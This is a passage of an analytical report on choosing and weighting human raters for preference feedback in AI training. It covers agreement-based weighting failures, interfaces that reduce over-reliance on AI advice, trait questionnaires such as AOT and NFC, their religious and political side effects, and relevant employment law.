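*CHARM* (Fang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) used a questionnaire about people's attributes to predict their feedback. Forty-six people, recruited in the atrium of a university building, watched simulated robots assemble nuts and prepare coffee. The robot paused after every 30 actions so that they could rate it on a five-point scale. They had already completed the questionnaire, which covered their trust in robots, experience with robots, education, teaching experience, teaching style and Big Five personality traits.

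Fang and colleagues then trained a model to predict the ratings. With only a measure of the robot's performance, it predicted 32.6% of ratings correctly. Adding the questionnaire answers raised this to 55.8%. When the model predicted only whether a rating was positive or negative, adding the answers raised its accuracy from 79.4% to 87.0%.

These gains may not carry over to new raters. Fang and colleagues divided the 4,655 ratings at random, so the same people could appear in both the training and the test data. Each of the 46 raters had answered 28 questions, probably enough to tell them apart. The model could have learned that a particular person rates generously without learning anything general about the attributes. A fairer test would leave all of a person's ratings out of the training data and then predict them from the questionnaire.

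Predicting how someone will rate a robot is also different from predicting how accurate they will be, meaning how well their ratings will match the measure of the robot's performance. Experience with robots had the highest correlation with accuracy, at 0.25, followed by education at 0.16. With only 46 people, the true correlation for robot experience could plausibly be from −0.04 to 0.50. Both attributes are closer to job knowledge than to thinking style.

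### Consistency and accuracy

Developers could also give more weight to raters who answer consistently. In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found many inconsistent ratings in PRISM and in PluriHarms, where 100 people rated the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. One person in PRISM gave the same exchange of greetings scores of 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues report that filtering out inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts in PluriHarms and moved mean ratings by over 13 points.

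The second figure overstates the effect of filtering. According to the paper's appendix, 13.2 points is the difference between the more consistent and the less consistent half of the raters. If both halves supplied the same number of ratings, dropping the less consistent half would raise the overall mean by only about 6.6 points. The appendix also compares simulated panels of five raters with panels drawn from everyone. 17 prompts changed verdict when all five raters came from the more consistent half, and 11 did when all five came from the less consistent half. Some verdicts were evidently so close to the cut-off of 50 that a change of panel in either direction could flip them.

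The flips also don't show that the filtered verdicts were better, because there is no set of correct harm ratings to check them against. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model. Their inconsistency measure compares how much a person's ratings vary within a theme with how much they vary across random sets of prompts. A careful rater who recognised that one question about weapons was harmless and another dangerous could therefore look inconsistent.

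Showing a rater the same item twice is a cleaner test, but it only sets bounds on their accuracy. If a rater changes their answer to a two-option question, exactly one of the two answers is right. Someone who repeats 80% of their judgments can therefore be between 10% and 90% accurate on average. Someone who repeats every judgment could be right about everything or wrong about everything. Ghafouri and colleagues make a similar point about raters who consistently take "helpful" to mean "informative", and who would pass a consistency check even if the developer had meant something else.

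In an analysis of 97 people in PluriHarms, traits did little to predict who was inconsistent. Three psychological factors had coefficients close to zero, and background characteristics added little. This is discouraging for trait priors, although the analysis did not test AOT or NFC separately.

### When most raters make the same mistake

The most serious problem with learning weights from agreement is that it gives more weight to raters who share the common error. *A General Model for Aggregating Annotations* (2023) calls Dawid–Skene's method of inferring reliability "a popularity contest for labels".

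Suppose five raters judge a large set of comparisons, 30% of which include a persuasive wrong answer. All five are right on 90% of the ordinary comparisons. When there is a persuasive wrong answer, four of them choose it 90% of the time, while the fifth, Kim, still chooses the right answer 90% of the time. Within each kind of comparison, the raters' errors are independent.

| | True accuracy | Accuracy estimated from agreement | Weight from agreement |
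|---|---|---|---|
| Kim | 90% | 66% | 0.66 |
| Each of the other four | 66% | 90% | 2.20 |

The method treats the answer that the four usually choose as the truth, so it rates them as more reliable than Kim when they are less reliable. It gives Kim's vote less than a third of the weight of anyone else's. More ratings would make these estimates more certain without correcting them.

A trait prior would not correct this if the developer estimated b from the same ratings. If people like Kim tended to score high on AOT, the trait would predict disagreement with the consensus, and the estimate of b would be negative. The developer would then give less weight to open-minded raters because they resisted the persuasive answers.

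AI models can share many of their errors. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice questions. On average, 87% of the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. Human raters may share fewer errors, but a group's majority can be wrong even when some of its members are right.

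Some methods of saving money could make the problem worse. *Minority Reports* (2025) estimates how likely a worker's label is to be in the minority and uses this to cancel assignments before the worker does them. If a developer applied such a rule to the five raters, it could cancel much of Kim's work, and the developer would never see the disagreement.

Gold items help because their correct labels don't depend on the raters. But a few gold items can have almost no effect if the developer simply adds them to the other ratings. Suppose each rater judges 1,000 comparisons, including 20 gold items with the same mix of ordinary and persuasive answers as the rest. Kim gets about 18 of the 20 right, but this raises Kim's estimated accuracy only from 66% to about 66.5%, because agreement with the majority still counts as accuracy on the other 980. The developer should estimate the weights from the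 gold items alone and include plenty of persuasive wrong answers among them.

Even correct weights would not be enough for this panel, because Kim's weight would be 2.20 and the other four raters, with a combined weight of 2.65, could outvote Kim. The developer needs to find out which answers are right, and disagreements are a good place to look. Kim would disagree with all four of the others on about 22 of every 100 comparisons and be right on about 18 of those. An expert who checked even ten of these disagreements would probably notice that Kim is usually right. The expert should also check some unanimous verdicts, because all five raters would choose the persuasive wrong answer on about 2 of every 100 comparisons. These checks won't help if the expert finds the same answers persuasive.

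Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, use a different outside standard, the rate at which experts prefer a stronger model's answers to a weaker model's. They then measure how often each user prefers the stronger model's answers. If experts do so 74% of the time, a fully attentive user should do so about as often, while someone who clicks at random should do so 50% of the time. Setting the standard takes only a few tens of expert judgments. In tests with 400 simulated users, training on the most attentive 80% raised the model's win rate by 1 to 6 points. The method should work well against careless clicking, but someone who prefers the stronger model's answers because they sound more convincing would also appear attentive.

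*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* weights individual comparisons instead of raters. An AI judge estimates the probability that the chosen answer reflects a cognitive bias, and a higher estimate lowers β for that comparison. This can work even when most raters make the same mistake. In experiments where three-quarters of the simulated preferences favoured the biased answer, the method made the trained model less likely to prefer such answers. But for some kinds of bias, the AI judge tended to point to the wrong answer, and the researchers needed 20 labelled examples of each kind to correct it.

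Weighting each comparison also avoids assuming that a rater is equally reliable on all of them. Liu, Shi and Sun point out that a single β for each rater cannot represent someone who judges some kinds of prompt well and others badly. The four raters who were misled by the persuasive answers were as accurate as Kim on all the other comparisons, so giving them a low weight on every comparison would waste most of their good judgments.

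## Matching raters to tasks and changing the conditions of rating

A rater who falls for persuasive answers may still judge ordinary ones well, so a developer could give that rater different work instead of giving their ratings less weight. Assigning work by trait requires an interaction, meaning that raters who score high and low on the trait differ more on some tasks than on others. The accuracies in the table are invented.

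| | Short factual answers | Long persuasive answers |
|---|---|---|
| High scorers | 80% | 75% |
| Low scorers | 78% | 60% |

Suppose half of the raters are high scorers, and half of the answers are persuasive and half factual. If the high scorers judge the persuasive answers and the low scorers judge the factual ones, average accuracy is 76.5%. Random assignment gives about 73%, and the opposite assignment gives 70%. But if the low scorers were 5 points worse on both kinds of answer (75% and 70%), the average would be 75% however the developer divided the work. When a trait improves accuracy equally on every task, developers have a reason to hire high scorers, but they gain no accuracy by matching raters to tasks.

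A developer who has to divide tasks among raters can still give all of them the better interface. Matching interfaces to raters' traits is therefore worthwhile only if groups with different traits do best with different interfaces, or if the better interface is slow and one group gains little from it.

### Making people think before they accept advice

The best evidence for an interaction involving need for cognition (NFC) concerns how an interface presents AI advice. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) showed 199 American Mechanical Turk workers pictures of meals and asked them to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and choose a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time.

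Two ordinary interfaces showed the AI's suggestion and an explanation straight away. Three others used what the researchers call cognitive forcing, which interrupts quick, habitual decisions. One made people decide before they saw the advice and then let them change their answer, one made them wait 30 seconds for the advice, and one showed the advice only if they clicked a button. Some people had no AI.

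On questions the AI got wrong, people found the right ingredient 49% of the time without AI, 8% with the ordinary interfaces and 27% with cognitive forcing. Forcing reduced the share who adopted the AI's wrong ingredient from 64% to 48%. Over all the questions, however, accuracy was almost the same with both (56% and 57%), which implies that forcing lowered accuracy by about 5 points when the AI was right. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment does not show that deciding first works better than waiting or clicking.

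Buçinca and colleagues then split people at the median score on four NFC items. The table covers only questions the AI got wrong.

| | High NFC, ordinary | High NFC, forcing | Low NFC, ordinary | Low NFC, forcing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient | 8% | 29% | 9% | 26% |
| Also chose the best replacement | 2% | 11% | 3% | 6% |
| Adopted the AI's wrong ingredient | 77% | 57% | 50% | 37% |

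They conclude that forcing helped people high in NFC more, mainly because complete answers (the second row) improved significantly only in that group. But significance in only one group does not show that the groups differ, and the paper reports no test of the difference. The gains in complete answers were 9 and 3 points. Judging by the standard errors, the 6-point difference could plausibly be anywhere from −2 to 14. The gains in finding the right ingredient were 21 and 17 points, which is hardly an interaction.

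The last row is evidence against the idea that NFC protects raters from wrong AI advice. With the ordinary interfaces, people high in NFC adopted the AI's wrong ingredient more often than people low in NFC, who made more mistakes of their own. People high in NFC still did better across all the questions, probably because they also used the AI's advice more when it was right.

Both groups did better with forcing when the AI was wrong, so the interaction, even if real, gives no reason to assign interfaces by NFC. It would mean that the people who most need help gain least from forcing. High scorers also trusted and liked the forcing designs less than the ordinary ones, while low scorers showed no such difference. The researchers therefore suggest that people low in NFC might benefit from stricter designs and still accept them.

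### Support that adapts to need for cognition

Later work used NFC in deciding what support to give. In *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2026) asked people to choose the better of two sets of exercises for a fictional person with particular goals and medical conditions. For each question, the system could give no help, an explanation without a recommendation, a recommendation with an explanation, or help on request.

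The researchers first recorded the choices of 142 people who received these kinds of help more or less at random. They then used a reinforcement learning algorithm to estimate which kind worked best in each of 64 situations. Each situation combined the person's NFC (high or low), the subject of the question, whether the AI was right, and two measures of what the person already knew. The resulting rule, called a policy, chose the help with the best expected result. The researchers optimized one policy for immediate accuracy and another for how much people learned for later questions without help.

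In an experiment with 316 people, the accuracy policy beat a fixed interface that always showed a recommendation and an explanation. The gains, estimated from the test statistics, were roughly 0.5 standard deviations for people low in need for cognition (NFC) and 0.7 for people high in NFC. With the policy, people high in NFC got 75% of the questions right, compared with 59% for people without help and 71% for the AI alone. In a second experiment, with 964 people, the policy again beat the fixed interface in both groups, and it also beat a policy that chose help at random.

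NFC seems to have contributed little to this success, since the accuracy policies for high and low scorers did not differ significantly (p = 0.10). The experiments cannot show how much it added, because no group received a policy that ignored NFC. Most of the gain seems to have come from withholding advice when the AI was wrong. The system could do this because the researchers told it which answers were wrong, and a developer who already knew that would have little need for raters.

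NFC did affect the learning policy, which more often gave low scorers an explanation without a recommendation. Low scorers learned more with this policy than with the accuracy policy in the first experiment, but this result did not replicate in the second. In the second experiment, low scorers who always received explanations alone learned more than those who also received recommendations, but they followed the AI's errors more often, perhaps because they thought about the explanations and found them convincing.

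People high in NFC also used optional help more often. When people could click to see the AI's advice, those high in NFC did so 52% of the time and those low in NFC 21%. On reflection problems, however, Shaw and Nave found that people high in NFC consulted the AI less. The results may differ because the exercise questions often depended on facts that people could not work out for themselves. If raters treat a search button as people treated the advice button, those low in NFC will rarely press it, and a developer would do better to show the search results to everyone.

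### Test questions instead of questionnaires

A developer can find out who accepts wrong advice by deliberately giving people some and checking their answers. Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Personalising AI assistance based on overreliance rate in AI-assisted decision making*, using logic puzzles in which people applied rules to choose medicines for sick aliens. The AI's advice was deliberately wrong on some puzzles, which served as probe questions. Among 147 people, answers to two probe questions identified who was in the more over-reliant half with 92% accuracy. Adding NFC, openness or response times did not improve this figure. The figure may be somewhat inflated, because the probe questions and the behaviour they predicted came from the same ten minutes.

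In a second experiment, with 526 people, the researchers used two probe questions to classify each person and then changed the support that person received. The matched policy gave over-reliers no advice when the AI was wrong and gave everyone else advice on every question. The table shows how many points people scored above or below the AI's accuracy.

| Support | Over-reliers | Others | Everyone |
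|---|---|---|---|
| Matched to the person | +3 | +5 | +4 |
| Advice shown first on every question | −3 | +9 | +4 |
| Matched to the wrong group | −3 | +8 | +3 |
| Chosen at random | −10 | +9 | 0 |

Matching clearly helped the over-reliers, whom the researchers identified by their behaviour and who needed help most. The differences among the others were not significant. Overall, matching did no better than showing everyone the advice first. Like the exercise policy, it relied on knowing when the AI was wrong.

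This experiment also provides rare direct evidence on how actively open-minded thinking (AOT) relates to reliance on wrong AI advice. Over-reliers scored lower on seven AOT items (p < 0.001), which implies a correlation of at least 0.14 in a sample of this size. They also scored lower on NFC, but that difference was not significant here (p = 0.13, implying a correlation of about 0.07), although it had been in the first experiment (p = 0.038, implying about 0.17). Over-reliers also reported putting in less effort, so the link with AOT may partly reflect how seriously people took the study. AOT looks more promising than NFC, but a developer who can ask two probe questions has little reason to use either.

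### Assigning work by knowledge

Domain knowledge probably interacts with the task much more strongly than thinking style does. Suppose doctors are right about 85% of medical answers and 60% of programming answers, and programmers the reverse. Giving each group its own subject would raise average accuracy from 72.5% to 85%. Beck and colleagues' workers missed most of the errors that required knowledge of emissions rules, and a specialist should help most with such errors. But in Jones and colleagues' experiments, students who reported more knowledge were no better at resisting the persuasive advisor.

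*Learning Personalized Decision Support Policies* (Bhatt, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that learns which support suits each person, so a developer doesn't have to decide this in advance. The tool uses a contextual bandit, a method that tries different options, observes the results and increasingly chooses what has worked in similar cases. In simulations, the researchers identified the patterns of expertise for which a personal policy beats one policy for everybody. A developer could use the same method to send each kind of question to the raters who judge it best, if enough of the questions have known answers to learn from.

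Reward-learning methods can also choose which rater to ask about each comparison. *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* found that a less precise rater is often more informative than a more precise one. Suppose a developer knows that answer A is better than B but not whether the gap in reward is 4 or 8. Under the formula for raters' choices, a precise rater with β = 2 would choose A more than 99.9% of the time in either case, so the developer could hardly tell from those choices which gap was correct. A less precise rater with β = 0.5 would choose A 88% of the time if the gap were 4 and 98% if it were 8, so the developer could work out the gap from repeated choices.

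This works only if the developer knows each rater's β and the raters' errors are random rather than shared. As with weighting, a trait score would help only until the developer could estimate β from the rater's own record.

### Time, order, reference material and pay

Changing the conditions of rating can help every rater at once. Time pressure has a large effect. Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023), in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, gave the alien puzzles to 316 people. Half saw a clock for the whole session and a suggested limit of one minute per puzzle. The table shows how often people gave the same answer as the AI when its advice was wrong or second-best, and how long each puzzle took.

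| When people saw the advice | Followed flawed advice, no clock | Followed flawed advice, clock | Time per puzzle, no clock | Time per puzzle, clock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 41% | 59% | 76 seconds | 41 seconds |
| After deciding | 36% | 44% | 79 seconds | 55 seconds |

When timed, people who decided before seeing the advice followed flawed advice 15 percentage points less often, but they took about a third longer on each puzzle. Their accuracy was only 2 points higher (76% against 74%), and the difference was not significant. For ordinary decisions, this approach might not be worth the extra time.

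Forcing might be useful for collecting training data, because an interface that replaces some shared errors with random ones can improve the reward model even if the raters' average accuracy stays the same. In the meal experiment, though, even with forcing, 48% of people chose the AI's ingredient when it was wrong and only 27% chose the right one, so the most popular answer was still wrong.

A developer could apply this to rating by hiding the model's explanations at first. In the loan example, raters would choose between three and five years, then read the explanations and choose again. The first choice is worth keeping because the explanations cannot have influenced it. The method suits questions with short answers but not essays, since raters have nothing to decide until they read the essay.

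Having raters decide first is also weak protection against a model that can argue with them. All the students in Jones and colleagues' experiments answered the questions before they talked to the advisor, and many still abandoned right answers. Telling them the truth after each conversation helped only against an advisor with a bad record.

Letting raters choose when to see AI advice seems to do little for their accuracy. In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026) asked 80 people whether pairs of photographs showed the same man. An AI that was 92.5% accurate gave advice either automatically or on request. When people had to ask, they did so for 27% of the pairs, and their overall accuracy was no better or worse than with automatic advice. They missed some correct advice by not asking, and tended to follow the advice they did ask for.

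Independent reference material is a better candidate because it doesn't come from the model being judged. In Nahar and colleagues' study, search results affected ratings of badly wrong answers far more than NFC did. But raters would need time to read this material, and a strict time limit per item could cancel the benefit.

Several of these experiments paid a bonus to the best performers, but none compared different payments. A single prize gives most people little reason to try harder. Paying every rater for accuracy on hidden gold items would reward checking more directly. Paying for agreement with other raters would reward the errors that most of them share.

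### Passing states

Conditions can affect raters even after those conditions change. In an earlier experiment with 159 people, Swaroop and colleagues alternated five-minute blocks with and without a clock. People who had worked with the clock kept about the same pace after it was removed. Among people whose first block had no clock, reliance on the AI in that block did not predict later reliance, but among those who started with a clock, it did. These two comparisons included only 41 and 59 people, but the result is a reason to test applicants under the conditions in which they will work.

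*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* provides a framework for studying such effects, in which a rater's state is their current emotions, attention and self-control. A rater state shift is a lasting change in that state caused by working conditions or outside pressures. It becomes a rater state confound when it changes which answer the rater records as better. The paper focuses mainly on emotional strain, for example among people who move between labelling harmful content and comparing model answers. Most public evidence of such strain comes from content moderation, and much less is known about people who only compare answers.

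The reward model learns from a mixture of judgments that raters make in different states. Suppose raters with β = 1 see an honest reply as better than a soothing one by 1 when they are rested and worse by 1 when they are under strain. They choose the honest reply 73% of the time when rested and 27% when strained. If they make 30% of their judgments under strain, they choose the honest reply 59% of the time overall, and the reward model learns a gap of only 0.37. If they make 60% under strain, they choose it 45% of the time, and the reward model scores the soothing reply higher.

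Like other shared errors, this one would remain with more raters, even if each rater's state were independent of the others'. Shared conditions such as a deadline also make raters' errors correlate. If any two raters' errors correlate at 0.1, the average of 100 raters is only about as precise as the average of nine independent raters.

Trait scores cannot be used to detect any of this, because a rater has the same score in the first hour of a shift and the sixth. All the raters in the example could have identical NFC and AOT scores. A trait might predict who copes better with a long shift, but the developer would first have to measure how ratings change over the day. Datasets often include the time of each rating, but they usually lack records of breaks, workload and what the rater had seen before. The companies that manage raters could record all three.

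Developers could check whether raters' accuracy changes during a shift by hiding items with known answers at random points in the day. If 50 raters each judged 20 such items early in their shifts and 20 late, developers could measure the average change in accuracy to within about 4 percentage points. For a single rater, the margin would be about 26 points, which is too wide to tell which raters were tired. For questions with no right answer, such as whether to soothe a user or be blunt, developers could randomise when raters see each pair of responses and check whether their preferences change over the shift.

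A developer that can detect a rater's temporary state can respond to it. In *Adjust for Trust* (2025), people worked through 30 problems with an AI that was right 71% or 64% of the time. Adapting the help to each person's current trust in the AI improved their reliance on it and their accuracy, and forced pauses reduced over-reliance. A developer might similarly give raters a break or a different task when their accuracy on hidden items falls.

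## Whose judgments are lost when raters are chosen by thinking style

People who score high in actively open-minded thinking (AOT) tend to be less religious and more liberal than low scorers, though some of the apparent link with religion came from the wording of the questionnaire. A developer who hires only high scorers will therefore collect fewer judgments from religious and conservative people.

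### The word "belief"

Several studies have found that religious people score much lower on AOT. Stanovich and Toplak list correlations from −0.58 to −0.70 between short AOT questionnaires and measures such as self-reported religiosity, Christian orthodoxy and religious fundamentalism. These results surprised them because more than a dozen of their own studies, which used longer questionnaires, had found correlations of only −0.25 to −0.40.

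Items about revising one's beliefs, such as "Beliefs should always be revised in response to new information or evidence", made up 50 to 71% of the short questionnaires, compared with 24 to 30% of the longer versions. Stanovich and Toplak suspected that religious people took "belief" to mean their faith, while others thought of something easier to give up. They later confirmed in an experiment that the word inflates the correlation between scores and religiosity. They had not noticed the problem when they wrote the items, and suggest this was because everyone involved was secular.

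Pennycook and colleagues tested a similar change by randomly giving 539 Americans either the original eight items or a version that mostly replaced "belief" with "opinion". The table shows how AOT scores correlated with other measures.

| Correlation of AOT with | "Belief" version | "Opinion" version |
|---|---|---|
| Religious belief | −0.42 | −0.20 |
| Traditional moral values | −0.37 | −0.17 |
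| Conservative opinions | −0.55 | −0.36 |
| Belief in conspiracies | −0.20 | −0.25 |
| Acceptance of science | 0.40 | 0.39 |

The new wording halved the correlation with religious belief but predicted belief in conspiracies and acceptance of science about as well as before. A developer would therefore probably lose little by using it. The researchers also slightly reworded two other items, so changing one word may not have caused the whole drop in correlation. People may also be more willing to change opinions than beliefs.

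Rewording the questionnaire has reduced the correlation between its scores and religiosity, but has not removed it. Stanovich and Toplak conclude that the real correlation is between −0.20 and −0.30. In a later paper, *Trust and Contested Beliefs*, they gave 682 people the reworded 13-item version and found a slightly stronger correlation of −0.33. Scores also correlated at 0.36 with liberal ideology.

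### Testing an item for bias

Researchers check a questionnaire for bias by looking for differential item functioning. An item shows it if people from different groups have different chances of agreeing with the item even when their overall scores are the same, as Columbia Public Health's *Differential Item Functioning* explains. A difference in average scores does not show bias, because the groups may really differ in the trait.

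Suppose a developer compares religious and non-religious applicants who all average 4.5 out of 6 on the AOT items other than the one about revising beliefs. On that item, the religious applicants average 3.4 and the non-religious applicants 4.6. When the item says "opinions" instead of "beliefs", the averages are 4.4 and 4.6. The two groups seem equally open-minded on everything else, so the original item probably measures something besides open-mindedness. The developer should reword it or drop it.

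Matching people on the other items works only if most of those items are fair. If they all put religious people at the same disadvantage, the matching would hide the bias.

Biased items are common in psychological questionnaires. Brandt, He and Bender (2021), in *Registered Report*, compared liberals and conservatives on 28 traits and attitudes, including need for cognition (NFC), using data from the United States and the Netherlands. They found that many items worked differently across the political spectrum. Correcting for this usually made little difference to the estimated gaps between the two groups, though it changed some conclusions. A developer therefore can't assume that a biased item has a large effect on the total score, or that it has none.

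Selecting raters by thinking style can also favor applicants from one country over another. In *The role of actively open-minded thinking*, a study of attitudes to genome-edited food, people in the United States and Switzerland completed an AOT questionnaire. Americans scored 0.17 standard deviations higher. If a developer had equal numbers of applicants from each country and hired the top 30% overall, it would hire about 33% of the Americans and 27% of the Swiss. But in Switzerland, answers to one item, about whether it is fine to be undecided on many issues, were unrelated to the rest of the scale. Part of the gap may therefore come from how people understood the questions.

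An unbiased questionnaire could still predict performance better in some groups than in others. In another study of 778 Americans, Pennycook and colleagues found that the "opinion" version correlated with acceptance of science at 0.46 among Democrats but 0.19 among Republicans. If AOT also predicted rating accuracy less well among Republicans, a cut-off would exclude many of them for little gain in accuracy. Nobody seems to have tested this on raters.

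### Who remains in the pool

The selection formula also predicts how hiring by AOT changes raters' averages on other traits. If the top 30% are hired, average religiosity changes by 1.16 standard deviations times the correlation between AOT and religiosity. The table assumes that both traits are normally distributed.

| Correlation | Change in average religiosity | Hired from the more religious half | Hired from the less religious half | More religious half's share of those hired |
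|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.25 | −0.29 SD | 23% | 37% | 38% |
| −0.33 | −0.38 SD | 21% | 39% | 35% |
| −0.65 | −0.75 SD | 11% | 49% | 18% |

The older wording could leave a developer with a pool in which fewer than one in five raters came from the more religious half of applicants, compared with more than one in three with the newer wording.

Even the smaller change is about as large as the benefit, a gain of 0.32 standard deviations in truth sensitivity. Average liberalism would also rise by about 0.41. A looser cut-off reduces the benefit and the side effects in proportion. If the developer rejected only the lowest-scoring 10%, truth sensitivity would rise and religiosity would fall by about 0.05 standard deviations each.

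The applicants may already be politically unrepresentative. In Pennycook and colleagues' first study, which recruited 375 Americans from Mechanical Turk in 2016, 153 people were liberal on both social and economic issues and only 60 were conservative on both. Selecting raters for actively open-minded thinking (AOT) would add to that imbalance.

Selecting raters for high scores on actively open-minded thinking (AOT) would not make the remaining raters more impartial. Stanovich and Toplak report that conservatives score lower on AOT than liberals but show no more myside bias. In a balanced pool, the two sides' biases partly cancel out. Republicans in Pennycook and colleagues' study scored about a quarter of a standard deviation below Democrats, so hiring the top 30% from equal numbers of each would give a pool that was 57% Democrats. With the myside bias that Hubeny and colleagues measured,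 and no change in truth sensitivity, this pool would accept 29% of false headlines that suited Democrats and 26% of those that suited Republicans, compared with about 27.5% of each in a balanced pool. Collecting more ratings from the same pool would not remove this small difference.

Other tests of thinking style may have similar side effects. *Atheists and Agnostics Are More Reflective than Religious Believers* combined published studies and found a correlation of −0.18 between scores on the Cognitive Reflection Test (CRT) and religious belief. At that correlation, hiring only raters who score in the top 30% on the CRT would lower average religiosity by about 0.2 standard deviations. However, *Analytic atheism and analytic apostasy across cultures* notes that some studies do not find the link in every country.

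The evidence on NFC is less clear. In *Revisiting the Relationship between Individual Differences in Analytic Thinking and Religious Belief*, NFC correlated at −0.18 with one measure of religiosity when people did a reasoning task first, but at 0.06 when they answered the questions about religion first.

### Accuracy and representation

The case for ignoring these side effects is that developers want true answers to factual questions, and a false answer is no better because some group believes it. On this view, a pool of raters does not need religious balance if the raters are accurate.

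Defenders of AOT can add that it is not just a measure of liberalism. In *Trust and Contested Beliefs*, Stanovich and Toplak asked people about nine disputed claims chosen to appeal to liberals, such as the claim that most living white Americans are descended from slave owners. Liberals were more likely to agree with each one. People high in AOT were not significantly more likely to agree with any, and were less likely to agree with five. AOT was also a better predictor than liberalism of how well people distinguished true conspiracies from false ones (0.36 against 0.21). The study tested only one side, however, because it did not include a matching set of claims chosen to appeal to conservatives.

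The case against choosing raters by thinking style is that raters are rarely asked only about facts. *The Past, Present and Better Future of Feedback Learning* (Kirk, Bean and colleagues, 2023) reviews 95 papers on training language models with human feedback and finds that the line between practical preferences and values is often unclear. For example, many projects aim for answers that are "helpful, honest and harmless", which combines usefulness, truth and moral judgment. Many also aim for "high-quality" answers without discussing whether people agree on what that means. Selecting raters with a thinking-style test therefore also influences whose idea of quality the model learns.

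One of the 13 items on the AOT questionnaire states that certain opinions are too important to abandon however good the case against them, and agreeing with it lowers the score. But Stanovich and Toplak point out that most people would refuse to accept that left-handed people are morally inferior, whatever the arguments for it. Someone thinking of that conviction could reasonably agree with the item. The score is therefore a more doubtful guide to good judgment on moral questions than on factual ones.

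How much it matters to lose these raters' judgments depends on the prompt. Suppose a user asks how old the universe is, and one answer says 13.8 billion years while the other says 6,000. The developer loses nothing of value by excluding raters who prefer the second answer. But an AOT cut-off would also exclude many religious people who would choose the first, whereas a gold item would exclude only raters who got it wrong. If both answers gave the right age but one mocked believers, the choice would no longer be purely factual.

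Suppose a user's dying father wants them to promise to raise their children in the family's faith, which the user no longer shares. One answer recommends making the promise out of loyalty, the other gently refusing out of honesty, and there is no answer key. If 80% of the more religious half of applicants and 20% of the less religious half prefer the first answer, the applicants as a whole are evenly divided. After selection by AOT, 43% of the raters would prefer it at a correlation of −0.25, and 31% at −0.65. With β = 1, the reward model would learn a gap of about 0.3 or 0.8 in favour of refusing, rather than zero.

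Selecting raters for actively open-minded thinking (AOT) could change the group's moral values as well as its religious makeup. In Pennycook and colleagues' study of 778 people, AOT correlated at 0.39 with how much people valued care and fairness, and at −0.16 with how much they valued tradition, loyalty, authority and purity. Hiring the 30% with the highest AOT scores would raise the raters' average on care and fairness by about 0.45 standard deviations and lower their average on the other values by about 0.19.

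Many prompts raise questions of both fact and values. A religious parent might ask whether their daughter should have the HPV vaccine, which protects against a sexually transmitted virus, and mention a worry that it would encourage sex. An answer can be right or wrong about how well the vaccine works and whether it affects behaviour. It can also be respectful or dismissive of the parent's values, and give more or less weight to the daughter's wishes. A single choice between two answers combines the rater's judgments on all of these, so a rater might prefer the less accurate answer because the other was condescending.

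The accuracy argument therefore holds for questions whose answers a developer can check, but for those the developer can select raters with gold items instead of a questionnaire. The argument gives no reason to select raters by AOT for questions of value.

### Separate pools and selection within groups

A developer could use one pool of raters for facts, chosen by their performance on gold items, and another for values, recruited to resemble the model's users. For the vaccine question, the first pool would mark any false statements, and the developer would correct or remove the inaccurate answers before the second pool chose among those that remained. Otherwise, the second pool might prefer an answer whose persuasive claims were false.

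Using two pools of raters costs more, and someone still has to decide which parts of an answer are factual. Raters could disagree about whether "this vaccine is safe" is a factual statement or a judgment about acceptable risk. The developer could send such cases to both pools and examine the disagreements.

The developer could also hire the top 30% of applicants within each religious group. With applicants split into a more religious half and a less religious half, each half would supply half of the raters. At a correlation of −0.25, the raters' average AOT score would fall only from 1.16 to 1.14 standard deviations above the mean, so the developer would lose about 2% of the expected gain in accuracy. The raters would still be about 0.1 standard deviations less religious than the applicants on average, because the less religious people within each half would tend to score higher on AOT.

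Selection within groups therefore loses little accuracy, but it requires the developer to ask applicants about their religion and apply different cut-offs. A developer could instead keep one cut-off and give more weight to ratings from underrepresented groups. If 38% of the raters came from the more religious half, weights of about 1.3 for them and 0.8 for the others would restore the balance but lose about 5% of the information in the ratings. However, weighting cannot recover the views of the people the test excluded. Religious people who passed an AOT test may differ from those who failed it, particularly on questions about loyalty and tradition.

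### Laws on testing workers

In the United States, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibits employment discrimination based on religion, but not on political opinion. The ban covers adverse impact, where a neutral-looking test excludes one protected group much more often than another. The employer must then show that the test is job-related and consistent with business necessity. It can still lose if it refuses to adopt an equally useful alternative that excludes fewer people in that group. A developer that relied on the AOT questionnaire might struggle to explain why it had not used a few gold items instead.

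Federal guidelines from 1978 treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as a sign of adverse impact. The rule covers race, sex and ethnic group, but it is also a useful benchmark for religion. In the table above, a correlation of −0.25 gives hiring rates of 23% and 37%, a ratio of 0.62. A court would compare actual religious groups, not halves of a scale, so the ratio in a real case could be quite different. An executive order in April 2025 told federal agencies to give adverse-impact cases low priority, but it did not repeal the statute or stop workers from suing.

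The Civil Rights Act of 1991 bars employers from adjusting test scores or using different cut-offs by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. This appears to rule out selecting raters within religious groups when the raters are employees.

The Americans with Disabilities Act prohibits medical examinations before a job offer and restricts them afterwards. Under federal guidance, a psychological test is medical if it is designed to reveal a mental disorder, but not if it measures only traits such as honesty, tastes or habits. The AOT and NFC questionnaires therefore seem not to be medical, but a test for anxiety or depression among raters who label disturbing material could be.

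The European Union's AI Act of 2024 classes AI systems as high-risk if employers use them to recruit or evaluate people, or to assign tasks by personal traits. Adding up 13 answers does not require an AI system, but software that learned from raters' answers which prompts to send them could well count as a high-risk system, which would bring duties such as risk management and human oversight. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying these duties, so a developer would need to check which dates apply.

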